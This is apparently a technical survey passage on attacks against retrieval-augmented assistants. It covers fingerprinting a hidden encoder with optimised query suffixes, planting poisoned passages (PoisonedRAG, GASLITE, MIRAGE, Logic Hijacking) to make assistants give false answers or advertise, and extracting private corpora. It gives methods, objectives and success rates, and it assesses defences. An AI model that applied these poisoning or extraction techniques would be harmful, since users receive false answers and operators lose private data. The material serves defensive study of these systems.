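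The names reflect an assumption about how people obtain access. Arzanipour and colleagues associate black-box adversaries with public services and white-box adversaries with insider threats and deployment leaks. This makes sense for a private encoder, but not for the boiler company's forum member, who got the retriever's weights from a public website. The white-box category requires only partial access to the internals, and anyone who reads the forum knows part of the corpus. Taken literally, the definitions make the forum member an Aware Insider, in the same category as a company engineer who can open the index and inspect the language model.

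The forum member is much weaker than the engineer. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the Aware Insider as having full model access, while the member has only the encoder. A member who never opens the support chat also cannot study its answers, which even the Unaware Observer can do. The four types are still useful for systems whose components are all private. With a public encoder, stating access separately for each component is clearer, as Tran and colleagues do for the corpus, the retriever and the generator. The forum member can read the encoder's weights and the public part of the corpus and can add posts, but cannot see the stored vectors or the language model's parameters.

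### Finding out which encoder a system uses

The only thing the forum member still doesn't know is which encoder the assistant uses. Two studies from 2026 show that an attacker who can ask the assistant questions may be able to work it out. Security researchers call this fingerprinting: identifying a hidden component from a system's behaviour. It also has legitimate uses, such as checking that a search provider runs the encoder it advertises.

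The earlier study, by Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, assumes that the corpus is public and that the assistant shows the passages it retrieved, in no particular order. The attacker puts the same question to the target and to a copy of the system built with each candidate encoder. The results are then compared with the Jaccard index:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

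S_v is the set of passages from the target and S_c is the set from the candidate. J is 1 if the sets are identical. The attacker rules out any candidate with a lower value and keeps sending queries until one candidate remains.

In a test of 13 public encoders on about 7,400 passages, 1,249 of 7,433 machine-written questions distinguished all the encoders when the system returned three passages, and 4,547 did when it returned five. All 11 strings of random characters also distinguished them. In AnythingLLM, another program for running RAG, the language model generally refused to answer random strings, but the program still displayed the retrieved passages, which were all the attacker needed.

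This method assumes that the right encoder is on the attacker's list. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, drop that assumption and do not require the attacker to have a copy of the corpus. (They call the problem unexplored, although Raelijohn and colleagues' paper came out in July 2026, about three months earlier.) Their method, TellTail, covers three interfaces: passages in ranked order, as search software often shows them; the top few passages without their order, as in an assistant that lists its sources; and the written answer alone.

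#### Generic queries

If passages are visible, the attacker can use ordinary questions. TellTail sends 20 of them and builds a small substitute corpus from all the passages returned. It then searches this corpus with each candidate encoder and accepts a candidate only if its results match the target's for all 20 questions.

The choice of questions matters when the order of the returned passages is hidden. Unrelated questions tend to have obvious best passages, which most encoders return. Twenty questions about a single subject, in this case Harry Potter, match many similar passages, and encoders differ more in which of these they return.

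#### Model-specific queries

If only the answer is visible, the attacker needs queries whose effect shows up in the text. TellTail constructs these separately for each candidate. It takes an ordinary question q and searches for a suffix s, 30 tokens of mostly meaningless text, that moves the question's vector towards an unrelated subject:

s* = argmax_s sim(E(q ‖ s), z)

E is the candidate encoder, and q ‖ s is the question followed by the suffix. The target z is usually the vector of an unrelated passage. If the attacker sees only the assistant's answers, z is instead the average vector of ten passages about one topic. For example, the question might be about George Washington while the suffix steers the search towards Harry Potter. The query also asks the assistant to describe the passages it received. If the assistant describes Harry Potter, it probably uses the encoder the attacker built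 the suffix for.

Fingerprinting works only if the suffix fails on other encoders, because otherwise a successful query would not indicate which encoder the system uses. In other attacks, such poor transfer is usually a nuisance. When Chaudhari and colleagues tested a passage optimised for the encoder Contriever on two others, DPR and ANCE, it did not reach the top five results with either.

At first the suffixes transferred too well between encoders, because 99.2% of them contained at least one word from the target passage, and many encoders give similar embeddings to texts that share words. Garra and colleagues therefore barred the search from using the half of the encoder's vocabulary most closely related to the target.

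| | Target passage in the top three, right encoder | Target passage in the top three, wrong encoder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words allowed | 99.4% | 56.2% | 1.8 |
| Related words blocked | 91.4% | 3.0% | 30 |

The ratio measures how much an attacker learns from a successful query. If two encoders seem equally likely beforehand, then at these average rates a success makes the right one only 1.8 times as likely as the other when all words are allowed, and about 30 times as likely when related words are blocked. Blocking related words makes the suffixes fail a little more often on the right encoder, but this matters little to an attacker who can send ten or twenty of them.

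#### Results and unknown encoders

TellTail returns the name of an encoder if exactly one candidate passes the test, "unknown" if none passes, and no verdict if several do. Garra and colleagues deployed 53 encoders one at a time over 8.8 million web passages. The attacker had access to 19 of them, including one commercial encoder from OpenAI, so the correct answer for the other 34 was "unknown".

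| What the attacker sees | Method | Queries | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked passages, at least the top two | Generic | 20 | 100% |
| Top three passages, unordered | Model-specific | 400 | 94.3% |
| Written answer only | Model-specific | 190 | 92.5% |

An attacker who could see at least ten ranked passages needed only one ordinary question. The answer-only rate was the same in a second test on about 2,400 medical passages.

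The right answer was "unknown" for 34 of the 53 encoders, so a program that always answered "unknown" would score 64%. The figures in the table are well above that, but some other results are not. When the attacker saw three passages without their ranking, the 20 Harry Potter questions gave only 69.8%. Unrelated questions never gave more than 58% without the ranking, even when the attacker saw 50 passages.

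The model-specific method sometimes mistook an unknown encoder for one on the list. It identified nomic-v1 as nomic-v1.5, a closely related release, and in the answer-only test no threshold could separate the two, because the queries built for v1.5 worked perfectly on v1. This error might not matter to an attacker, because a document optimised for one encoder may well work on another that responds to the same odd queries in the same way, though Garra and colleagues did not test this. A fine-tuned encoder might likewise resemble the public model it came from. When passages were visible, TellTail also confused gte-base with bge-base, and the researchers could not explain why.

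### Reranking, rewriting and countermeasures

Garra and colleagues tested TellTail in a more realistic setup by installing OpenWebUI on their own machines and loading it with a Harry Potter novel and several computer science textbooks. They kept its default chunking and query generation, in which a language model writes the search queries, and turned on a reranker. TellTail was right about 44 of the 53 encoders (83.0%). It missed three of the 19 encoders on its list and falsely recognised six that were not on it.

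Reranking made almost no difference. The retriever passed its best 100 chunks to the reranker, which chose three. For 134 of the 190 model-specific queries, all 100 chunks came from the Harry Potter novel when the matching encoder was in use, so any reranker would have had to choose from the novel. Raelijohn and colleagues also found that their attack still worked with a reranker, and the number of useful machine-written questions rose from 1,249 to 1,860. That increase needs some caution, because a reranker also makes the target's results differ from those of the correct encoder running without one. A rule that rejects every mismatch might therefore reject the correct encoder too.

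Query generation was a bigger obstacle because it could alter the suffix before the search. The attackers tried to prevent this by first sending a message that asked the language model to search for their next message word for word. Even so, the share of queries for which all three top chunks came from the novel fell from 96% to 84%. In a separate test without query generation, that share fell to 35% when the researchers kept only half of each suffix and to 2% when they kept a quarter. An operator could probably disrupt this version of the attack by shortening or rewording every question before searching. Rewriting seems less likely to stop the generic method where passages are visible, because that method uses ordinary questions, which have no suffix to damage.

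Raelijohn and colleagues tested a minimum similarity score, below which the system returns nothing. A minimum of 0.50 made all their specially written queries useless, and 0.60 reduced the useful machine-written questions from 1,249 to 194. The effect on retrieval depends on the encoder. For MiniLM-L6, a minimum of 0.60 hardly affected how high the first relevant passage ranked within the top ten. The same minimum made LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, almost useless. With e5-large-v2, it removed none of the 1,000 passages returned for each question, so it did not harm retrieval but would presumably also do little to disguise that encoder.

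They also suggest hiding the retrieved passages from users, but customers could then no longer check where an answer came from. TellTail achieved 92.5% success using answers alone, so hiding the passages would probably give the company little secrecy.

The boiler company might have more success looking for the attack in its logs, because identifying the encoder from answers takes 190 queries with gibberish suffixes, which few customers would write. Garra and colleagues admit that the queries look unnatural, but they expect other optimisation methods to produce more natural ones. They did not test systems that combine vectors with keyword search, which might respond less predictably to the suffixes. They leave specific defences to future work, but advise designers to defend against the attacks that knowing the encoder makes possible rather than rely on keeping its identity secret.

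## How much does knowing the encoder help an attacker who can only add text?

An attacker who knows the encoder can predict how a text will rank, but a high rank is not enough to change an answer. Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. It must be among the top-k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer when the text is in its context (the generation condition). Knowing the encoder's weights can help only with the retrieval condition, because the generation condition doesn't depend on the encoder.

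A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. A forum post that only repeats the question about the pressure valve will rank well but give the language model no answer to use. A post with arguments for a ten-year interval but no mention of valves or replacement might change the model's answer if it were retrieved, but it probably won't be. Zou and colleagues tested both kinds of text on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. Texts containing only the question took every place in the top five, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. False statements without the question took 48% of the places, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions.

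### A part for each condition

In *PoisonedRAG*, a planted text P is two shorter texts joined together:

P = S ⊕ I

The attacker uses I to change the answer and S to get the text retrieved. The attacker generates I first, by prompting a language model for about 30 words that support the wrong answer. The attacker then gives I and the question to a language model, and generates a new I if the model doesn't output the wrong answer. With GPT-4, this took between one and three attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

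An attacker without the retriever's weights simply uses the question as S, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. For the boiler company, P would be the customer's question about the valve followed by a short false statement about the interval. An attacker with the weights can look for something better:

S = argmax_S′ sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Q is the question, f_Q encodes questions, and f_T encodes passages. The two encoders are often the same model. The search starts from the question and replaces one token at a time using HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which replacement will raise the similarity most. The search took about 26 seconds per text.

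The researchers targeted 100 questions per dataset and planted five texts for each. The system retrieved five passages per question. HotpotQA also draws on Wikipedia, while MS MARCO consists of web pages from Microsoft's search engine. The success rates below are for PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, with Contriever as the encoder.

| Dataset | Genuine texts | Success without weights | Success with weights | Top-five places taken without weights | Top-five places taken with weights |
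|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 94% |

PaLM 2 is not unusual. Zou and colleagues tested eight language models on the three datasets, and the attack's average success rate over all 24 combinations is 94% whether or not the attacker has the encoder's weights.

The last two columns explain most of this. A text that opens with the exact question is already closer to it than almost any genuine passage, so knowing the weights helps little. Corpus size makes little difference for the same reason. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack that didn't use the weights still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions.

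On HotpotQA, the planted texts filled every retrieved slot in both versions, so the drop from 99% to 94% must have come from the generation condition. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's replacements slightly damaged the meaning of the text, and that a copied question helps the language model as well as the retriever. The drop is five questions out of 100, so chance could also explain part of it.

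The 2024 success rates may not hold for other set-ups. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *RefineRAG*, reran both versions on NQ with Llama 2 7B and got success rates of 54% without the weights and 59% with them. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% and 96% for the same language model. The planted texts took about 95% of the top-five places in both studies, so the difference arose after retrieval. Wang and colleagues chose their own wrong answers and counted only strict matches, either of which could have lowered the rates. But the weights made little difference in either study.

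They also share the assumption that the attacker knows exactly what the user will type. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions before the search, knowing the weights helped slightly more. On MS MARCO, the texts with copied questions took 70% of the places and the optimised ones took 80%, but the success rates were close, at 79% and 81%.

The message also has to be about the question. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested unrelated messages. The researchers took random offensive statements from a dataset, added one of 50 MS MARCO questions to the end of each, and planted one text per question. The text reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of the questions, depending on the encoder. When they replaced the copied question with 100 tokens chosen using the encoder's weights, the text ranked first for all 50 questions with all nine encoders. The 31% was for ANCE. With the same encoder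 and corpus, Zou and colleagues' copied-question texts took 91% of the top-five places. The tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Zou and colleagues' false statements were about the question, so both halves of the text pulled its vector in the same direction.

### One passage for many questions

Suppose the forum member owns a repair firm and wants the assistant to recommend it whenever a customer asks about boilers. Copying the question no longer works, because there are too many possible questions and the member does not know how customers will phrase them. GASLITE, the attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, is designed for this case, where the attacker has a sample of questions on a subject and wants one passage to rank well for others on the same subject.

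Let Emb(x) be the vector of a text x. A passage p reaches the top-k for a question q if its similarity to q is higher than that of the passage currently in kth place, which we can call ε_q. The attacker would like to satisfy this for as many questions as possible:

maximise, over p, the share of questions with Emb(q) · Emb(p) > ε_q

This is not something the attacker can compute. The values of ε_q depend on the corpus, which the attacker cannot read. Counting successes also gives no gradient, because a small change in the passage usually leaves the count the same. The researchers therefore maximise the total similarity to the questions in the sample Q:

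Σ_q Emb(q) · Emb(p) = |Q| × [(1/|Q|) Σ_q Emb(q)] · Emb(p)

The two sides are equal because the sum of several vectors' dot products with the same vector equals the dot product of that vector with their sum. The expression in square brackets is the average of the question vectors, or their centroid. The attacker only has to find a passage whose vector lines up with this one target, however many questions are in the sample.

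A two-dimensional example shows why this can work. Let all vectors have length 1, and let two customers' questions point at 10° and 50°. Their average is (0.814, 0.470), which points at 30°. Suppose the best genuine passage for each question is 25° from it, on the side away from the other question.

| Passage | Direction | Cosine with the question at 10° | Cosine with the question at 50° |
|---|---|---|---|
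| Genuine, answers the first question | −15° | 0.906 | 0.423 |
| Genuine, answers the second question | 75° | 0.423 | 0.906 |
| Planted, a copy of the first question | 10° | 1.000 | 0.766 |
| Planted, aimed at the average | 30° | 0.940 | 0.940 |

The passage at 30° answers neither question but outranks the genuine answer to each. The copy of the first question ranks first only for that question.

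The method fails if the questions are too different. If the second question moves to 70° and its genuine answer stays 25° away from it, the average points at 40°, which is 30° from each question. A passage there has a cosine of 0.866 with both questions and ranks below both genuine answers, even though its average similarity is the highest possible. A copy of the first question has a lower average, (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, but would outrank the genuine answer to that question. The paper's statement that fully maximising the objective guarantees a place in the top results is therefore too strong for cosine similarity, although its experiments show that success rises with the objective.

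An attacker who can plant several passages can deal with this by dividing the questions into groups. GASLITE forms the groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and aims one passage at the average of each. In the example, one passage at 10° and another at 70° would together win both questions.

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can easily compute the average. The gradients help most with the harder task of finding a text whose vector points in the right direction. GASLITE keeps the attacker's message at the start of the passage and adds 100 tokens after it. In each of 100 rounds, it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements at 20 positions, measures the actual similarity of each candidate, and keeps the best. It discards any candidate that the encoder would split into different tokens when given as text, since an attacker can submit only text. Optimizing one passage takes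 a little under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Most of the added text is gibberish, which a forum moderator would notice. A filter for unnatural text caught it in tests with the encoder E5, but a version of the attack that also optimised for fluency kept most of its success.

### Nine encoders

The researchers took questions from MS MARCO on eight subjects, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter. They gave GASLITE half the questions on each subject and tested it on the other half. The corpus had 8.8 million passages, so ten planted passages made up about 0.0001% of it and one about 0.00001%. The table gives the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten, averaged over the subjects.

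| Encoder | Similarity measure | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| MiniLM-L6 | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% |
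| all-mpnet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% |

Knowing the weights made a large difference here. When the researchers instead filled the end of a single passage with sample questions, it reached the top ten for 16% of the unseen questions with Contriever and for none with the other eight encoders. In a stronger method that also doesn't need the weights, a language model summarised the genuine top results for the sample questions, and the researchers added the summary to the message. With E5 and ten passages, this worked for 18% of the Harry Potter questions and 2% of the mortgage questions, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE, even though the summarising attacker could see the search results and the GASLITE attacker could not.

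In another test, closer to the forum member's plan, the researchers invented a brand of phone and planted ten advertisements for it among passages promoting real brands. Without optimisation, the advertisements never reached the top ten. After optimisation for E5, the invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. The iPhone appeared for 75%, although about 115,000 passages in the corpus mentioned it or its maker.

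These tests measure only the retrieval condition. To test the effect on answers, the researchers added ten of their passages to the seven Harry Potter books in OpenWebUI, which ran with its default settings and MiniLM-L6. They had optimised the passages for MS MARCO questions and did not control how OpenWebUI split the text. At least one planted passage reached the top three for 65% of 20 new questions about Harry Potter, but only 35% of the answers reflected the passages' negative portrayal of him. The unoptimised message reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed none of the answers.

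#### Why encoders differ

Part of the difference comes from the similarity measure. Longer vectors raise a dot product, so an attacker can do well against a dot-product encoder by finding a text with an unusually long vector. In one test with Contriever-MS, a question about the name of a film cowboy's horse scored 1.97 against the correct passage, 2.36 against itself, and 4.29 against the planted passage.

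As a simple defence, the operator can reject any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one. With Contriever-MS, such a filter caught GASLITE's passages. A version of the attack that kept its vectors shorter got past the filter but reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions, so much of Contriever-MS's weakness seems to come from vector length.

The similarity measure cannot be the whole explanation, because ANCE and multi-qa-mpnet also use the dot product but withstood the attack better than Arctic and E5, which use cosine. Another proposed factor is anisotropy, meaning that an encoder's vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. Two random texts have a high cosine similarity under E5 but not under MiniLM-L6, and E5 was easier to attack. In the two-dimensional example, one passage can more easily cover questions that lie close together.

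The researchers leave open whether anisotropy causes the weakness and suggest training encoders to spread their vectors more evenly. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tried a form of this and found no consistent gain in robustness. They studied encoders built from large language models, so the result may not apply to the smaller encoders in the table. Still, it gives operators little reason to expect an easy fix from training.

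#### Why Contriever is a poor stand-in

A single optimised passage reached the top ten for almost every unseen question with Contriever. With the other encoders, apart from the closely related Contriever-MS, ten passages did so for 54% of questions on average. The gap is wider when the attacker targets questions on every subject at once. With 100 passages, GASLITE reached the top ten for 94% of these questions with Contriever, 54% with Contriever-MS, and 0.5–19% with the other encoders.

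Contriever was the only one of the nine encoders with which a single passage of pasted-in sample questions reached the top ten for any unseen question on a subject. Its vectors can become very long, and it is the only one of the nine that was not trained on MS MARCO. The researchers expect encoders to be weaker on kinds of question they were not trained on.

Many poisoning studies nevertheless use Contriever, including those by Zou, Chaudhari and Wang and their colleagues. An attack that relies on Contriever's gradients may look much stronger than it would be against MiniLM-L6, which the boiler company is more likely to have chosen. The main result of *PoisonedRAG* is less affected, because its attack copies each question into the planted text and doesn't use the encoder's weights. When Zou and colleagues repeated their test with ANCE, this attack succeeded for 95% of the NQ questions.

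*GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested two encoders built from large language models, a more recent design. With ten passages, GASLITE reached the top ten for 43% of questions on a small Qwen3 encoder and 20% on Stella. Li and colleagues also report that, when the attacker has the encoder's weights, such encoders are more robust than older designs, and that larger Qwen3 models tend to be more robust than smaller ones.

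### Optimising on the wrong encoder

So far the attacker has had the weights of the deployed encoder. If the boiler company does not reveal which encoder it uses and the forum member has not identified it, the member has to optimise on a surrogate encoder and hope the result transfers to the deployed one.

Passages that GASLITE optimised for one encoder usually did not transfer to others. The exceptions were mostly between related encoders. Passages optimised for Contriever also worked on Contriever-MS, which is the same model with further training on MS MARCO. Passages also transferred between the two mpnet encoders, and between E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5. GASLITE was not designed to transfer, so these results do not show the best that an attacker could do.

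Li and colleagues tested attackers who optimise passages on one encoder and use them unchanged on another they cannot access. They reported in April 2026 that this was largely ineffective.

*RefineRAG* seems to suggest that knowing the encoder matters less, since Wang and colleagues describe the attack's transfer to unknown retrievers as strong. The attack targets one known question and has two stages.

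1. A language model drafts short passages that support the wrong answer. The attacker keeps only those that lead a second language model to give that answer, ranks them by their similarity to the question under a surrogate encoder, and has the best ones rewritten.
2. The attacker hides one word of a passage at a time, and a model trained to fill gaps suggests 20 replacements. The attacker keeps the replacements that most increase the similarity. Words that are essential to the question or the wrong answer stay as they are.

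The attacker needs only similarity scores for this, not gradients. Every replacement also has to fit its sentence, so the passages read more naturally than GASLITE's.

When the attacker added five texts per question, the attack succeeded for 90% of the NQ questions with Llama 2 7B. The threat model assumes that the attacker does not know the deployed retriever, but this test used Contriever as both the surrogate and the deployed encoder, so the 90% applies to an attacker who guessed correctly. The transfer tests kept Contriever as the surrogate and changed the deployed encoder. With Contriever-MS, success fell from 90% to 82% on NQ and from 83% to 64% on MS MARCO. With ANCE, the only encoder unrelated to Contriever, it was at most 70% on NQ.

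The passages in *RefineRAG* are on topic and share important words with the question, and most encoders will detect both. The second stage, which replaces words to suit Contriever, added fairly little even when Contriever was the deployed encoder. Without it, success on NQ was still 86%, although the planted texts took 73% of the top-five places instead of 89%. The first stage also uses the surrogate encoder to rank drafts, so the 86% still partly depends on the surrogate. GASLITE's added tokens depend much more on how one particular encoder responds to odd text. Garra and colleagues found the same pattern when they built queries to identify an encoder. Their suffixes worked on many encoders until the team blocked words related to the target passage.

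An attacker who knows the question but not the encoder may do best by copying the question into the added text. In Zou and colleagues' tests on NQ, texts that did this took at least 96% of the top-five places with Contriever, Contriever-MS and ANCE, without any surrogate. Wang and colleagues argue that the repeated question makes such texts easy to filter out, and their own texts repeat less and contain fewer grammatical errors. But a perplexity filter might be more likely to flag theirs, since their average perplexity on NQ was 118, compared with 55 for the copied-question texts.

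### What this means for the boiler company

Hiding the encoder will hardly protect the company if the forum member only wants to change the answer about the pressure valve. The member can put the likely question at the top of the post and the false interval underneath, as an honest member might when answering a common question. Knowing the encoder would let the member check the post's rank in advance, but Zou and colleagues' results suggest that the post would usually rank well without that check.

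The encoder matters much more for the advertisement, which has to appear for many questions the member has not seen. If the company uses MiniLM-L6 and the member knows this, the results for ten passages suggest that the advertisement would reach the top ten for roughly four questions in ten. A company that passes only three passages to its language model would be less exposed. If the member optimises for an unrelated encoder, the posts will probably do little better than ordinary advertisements, so the member has a good reason to identify the encoder first.

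Fine-tuning the encoder on the company's own support questions would probably give only partial protection, since GASLITE's passages transferred between Contriever and its fine-tuned version, Contriever-MS.

Choosing a more resistant public encoder may help the company more than keeping its encoder secret. Against an attacker with full access to the weights, switching from E5 to all-mpnet would have cut the success rate of ten added passages from 70% to 27%. E5 scores 41.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of search quality on MS MARCO, and all-mpnet scores 39.7. The company would have to repeat the comparison on its own documents, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap in attack success. Changing the encoder would also not protect against the valve post.

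## What else may the attacker know: questions, documents, answers and defences?

The valve post works only if the forum member can guess what customers will ask, and knowing the encoder does not help with that. A threat model should also specify whether the attacker can read the rest of the corpus, see the assistant's answers, and find out which defences the operator uses. Attacks that assume the same access to the encoder often differ in these other assumptions.

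### Questions

An attacker may know the exact wording of a question, only its topic, or nothing about what users ask. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve earlier attacks this way. Six need the exact wording, and five need sample questions on a topic. The last, LIAR, needs neither, but it does need the encoder's gradients and knowledge of other documents in the corpus.

Chen and colleagues' own attack, also called MIRAGE, is designed for an attacker at the lowest of these levels. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical article, and wants the assistant to give false answers about what the document says.

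1. A language model lists the document's factual claims and rewrites the document so that one or more of them are false.
2. The model invents questions that people might ask about each claim. It plays six kinds of reader, from a novice to an expert, based on a 1987 model of how people look for information. With three questions per reader, this gives 18 questions about a single claim.
3. The model works a few of these questions into the document's prose.
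4. The attacker improves the document in up to 20 rounds. A surrogate encoder measures its average similarity to a sample of the invented questions, and a surrogate language model answers a question with the false and genuine documents side by side. Another prompt compares the best and worst versions so far and suggests edits.

The attacker wants to maximise

success = E_q[ret(q) × gen(q)]

Here q is a real user's question, which the attacker never sees, and E_q is the average over all such questions. The term ret(q) is 1 if the planted document meets the retrieval condition from *PoisonedRAG* and 0 otherwise, and gen(q) is defined the same way for the generation condition.

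The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three datasets: biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe). In each trial they planted one document and tested it with the dataset's own question, which they had not used in the attack. The system used the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B and passed five documents to GPT-4o mini.

The paper's success rates cover only the trials in which the planted document reached the top five. A rate of 78.34%, for instance, is impossible with 1,000 trials but matches 593 out of 757. The last two columns below convert the rates into shares of all trials. The final column shows, for comparison, the attack from *PoisonedRAG* when it had only the invented questions to copy.

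| Target | Dataset | Reached the top five | False answer, if in the top five | False answer, all trials | *PoisonedRAG*, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| One claim | FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| One claim | TiEBe | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |
| Whole document | BioASQ | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| Whole document | FinQA | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
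| Whole document | TiEBe | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |

An attacker who targets one fact can be effective without knowing how users will phrase their questions. Falsifying a whole document is much harder, because a single text has to match many questions and cause the model to answer all of them wrongly.

The claim that this attacker knows nothing about the questions is too strong, because the attacker starts with the document that answers the test question and, when targeting a single claim, also has the correct answer. The invented questions were therefore very close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set of questions from another trial. The experiment tests an attacker who knows the subject but not the wording. An attacker with no knowledge of the users would also face the chance that nobody ever asks about that subject,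 which the experiment leaves out.

Guessing the questions well explained only part of the attack's success. On BioASQ, a simple false rewrite of the document succeeded in about 24% of all trials. With most of the other steps in place, adding the six kinds of reader raised the rate from 45% to 49%. Scoring each draft for its effect on a language model then raised it to 59%.

MIRAGE also depends less on the encoder than GASLITE does. The attackers used bge-m3 as their surrogate encoder, while the target used Qwen3. In a separate test, documents optimised for a commercial OpenAI encoder reached the top five in 75.1% of trials with bge-m3. As with *RefineRAG*, this is probably because the text is on topic.

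### Documents

Most threat models do not let the attacker read the corpus. Of the twelve earlier attacks in Chen and colleagues' comparison, only LIAR and one other need to know about documents already in it. Someone who can read a company's database has already broken into it or works there, and may be able to do more harm than they could by posting on a forum. Many attacks also don't require knowledge of the other documents, because a document that copies the question ranks well without it.

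An attack that works without read access to the corpus is more worrying, because more attackers could carry it out. But a filter tested only against attackers who lack that access has been tested under easier conditions, so an operator whose documents are mostly public should not rely on that filter.

The forum member can already read the forum and the manuals, and does not need an exact copy of a document. When Chen and colleagues started MIRAGE from a paraphrase of the genuine BioASQ document, the attack on a single claim succeeded in about 52% of all trials, compared with 59% when they started from the original.

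Public sources can also help an attacker choose a target. When the planted document reached the top five, it misled the model 78% of the time if one document in the corpus gave the correct answer, and 63% of the time if five did. A forum member who wanted an easy target would presumably look for a question that only one manual covers.

An attacker who can query the assistant may learn about private documents too. Tran and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a document and wants to know whether it is in the corpus, so they blank out some of its words and ask the assistant to fill them in. A correct reply is only weak evidence, because a language model may guess the words or remember them from training. A later method therefore compares the replies with those of a reference system to account for how hard the document is to guess.

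An attacker does not need to have a document beforehand to extract it. One part of the query, which can be random text from the web, steers the search, and another tells the model to repeat whatever was retrieved. In a more recent version, the attacker uses each leaked passage to write the next query and gradually works through the collection. A threat model that allows unlimited questions but treats the corpus as secret therefore has to specify what stops the assistant from repeating it. If the boiler company's assistant has no such protection, an attacker may be able to extract the contents of its staff wiki.

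### Answers

The attackers in *DenialRAG* and MIRAGE never query the target system. Such an attack leaves no queries in the operator's logs and works against assistants the attacker cannot use, such as those inside another company. An attacker who can query the assistant learns what it currently says, may learn which sources it cites, and can check whether the attack worked after planting text.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who knows the exact target question and its correct answer but sees only the assistant's written replies. For each target question, the attacker may send six queries, add one document and then ask the question once more to see the result.

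The first query is the target question. Five follow-ups ask which records the assistant trusts, what it has not been able to see, and whether it would accept the false answer if an authoritative source confirmed it. A language model then uses this conversation to write a short text that presents the correct answer as the earlier record and reports an invented correction. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the text gave the true count of 23 and cited a made-up production record for 24, and the assistant answered 24.

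Before planting the text, the attacker tests and revises it on local language models. The finished texts average 40 words and have the target question as their title. The attacker sends the last query after the only write, so they learn whether the attack worked but cannot use the result to improve the text.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with the full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The results below are for Contriever and Llama 3.1 8B, with five passages per question and one planted text for every attack. CorruptRAG-AK is an earlier attack that presents the correct answer as outdated.

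| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Hijacking, six queries | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| Logic Hijacking, no queries | 73% | 77% | 41% |
| Logic Hijacking, one generic conversation for all targets | 75% | 81% | 47% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, no queries | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, no queries | 34% | 33% | 14% |

These results do not show that the six queries help. The gain on NQ is nine questions out of 100 (p = 0.078), the gain on HotpotQA is smaller, and on MS MARCO the attack did slightly better without the queries. A larger study might find a real benefit on some kinds of question. But the language model sees only a few passages at a time, so the assistant's remarks about which records it trusts may be partly made up. If so, they would be of little use to an attacker.

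The wording of the text had a clearer effect. On NQ, success fell from 82% to 60% when the text reported the correction without first mentioning the correct answer. A text that kept the invented correction but stated that the correct answer was wrong reached 73%, although the difference from 82% could be due to chance. The attack's advantage also varied with the target. Its success averaged 60% over four language models and three datasets, compared with 56% for CorruptRAG-AK, which needs no queries.

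An attacker with more writes could plant a text, ask the question and, if the answer shows that the text failed, post a better version. Zhao and colleagues exclude such trial and error because repeated writes might expose the attacker. On a forum where members post every day, however, repeated writes could be hard to notice.

### Defences

A static attacker prepares a text without regard to the defence and uses it unchanged. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the text to get past it. Let S(p, D) be the success rate of a planted text p against a system with defence D, and let p_0 be a text written for an undefended system. Then

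max_p S(p, D) ≥ S(p_0, D)

The right-hand side is what a static test measures. The left-hand side is the best an adaptive attacker could do, and it can't be lower because that attacker could also use p_0. A static test can therefore show that a defence fails, but a drop in the success rate shows only that this text no longer works well.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack against several defences by replaying the same texts. InstructRAG, which has the language model reason about the retrieved passages before answering, reduced the attack's success rate on NQ only from 82% to 71%, and on MS MARCO the rate rose from 40% to 50%. This is good evidence that InstructRAG does not stop the attack. ASTUTE, which compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, looks much more effective because it reduced the rate on NQ from 82% to 30%. But the attacker already revises each text against a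 local language model and could add a copy of ASTUTE to that loop. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, so an attacker who knows the defence may succeed far more than 30% of the time.

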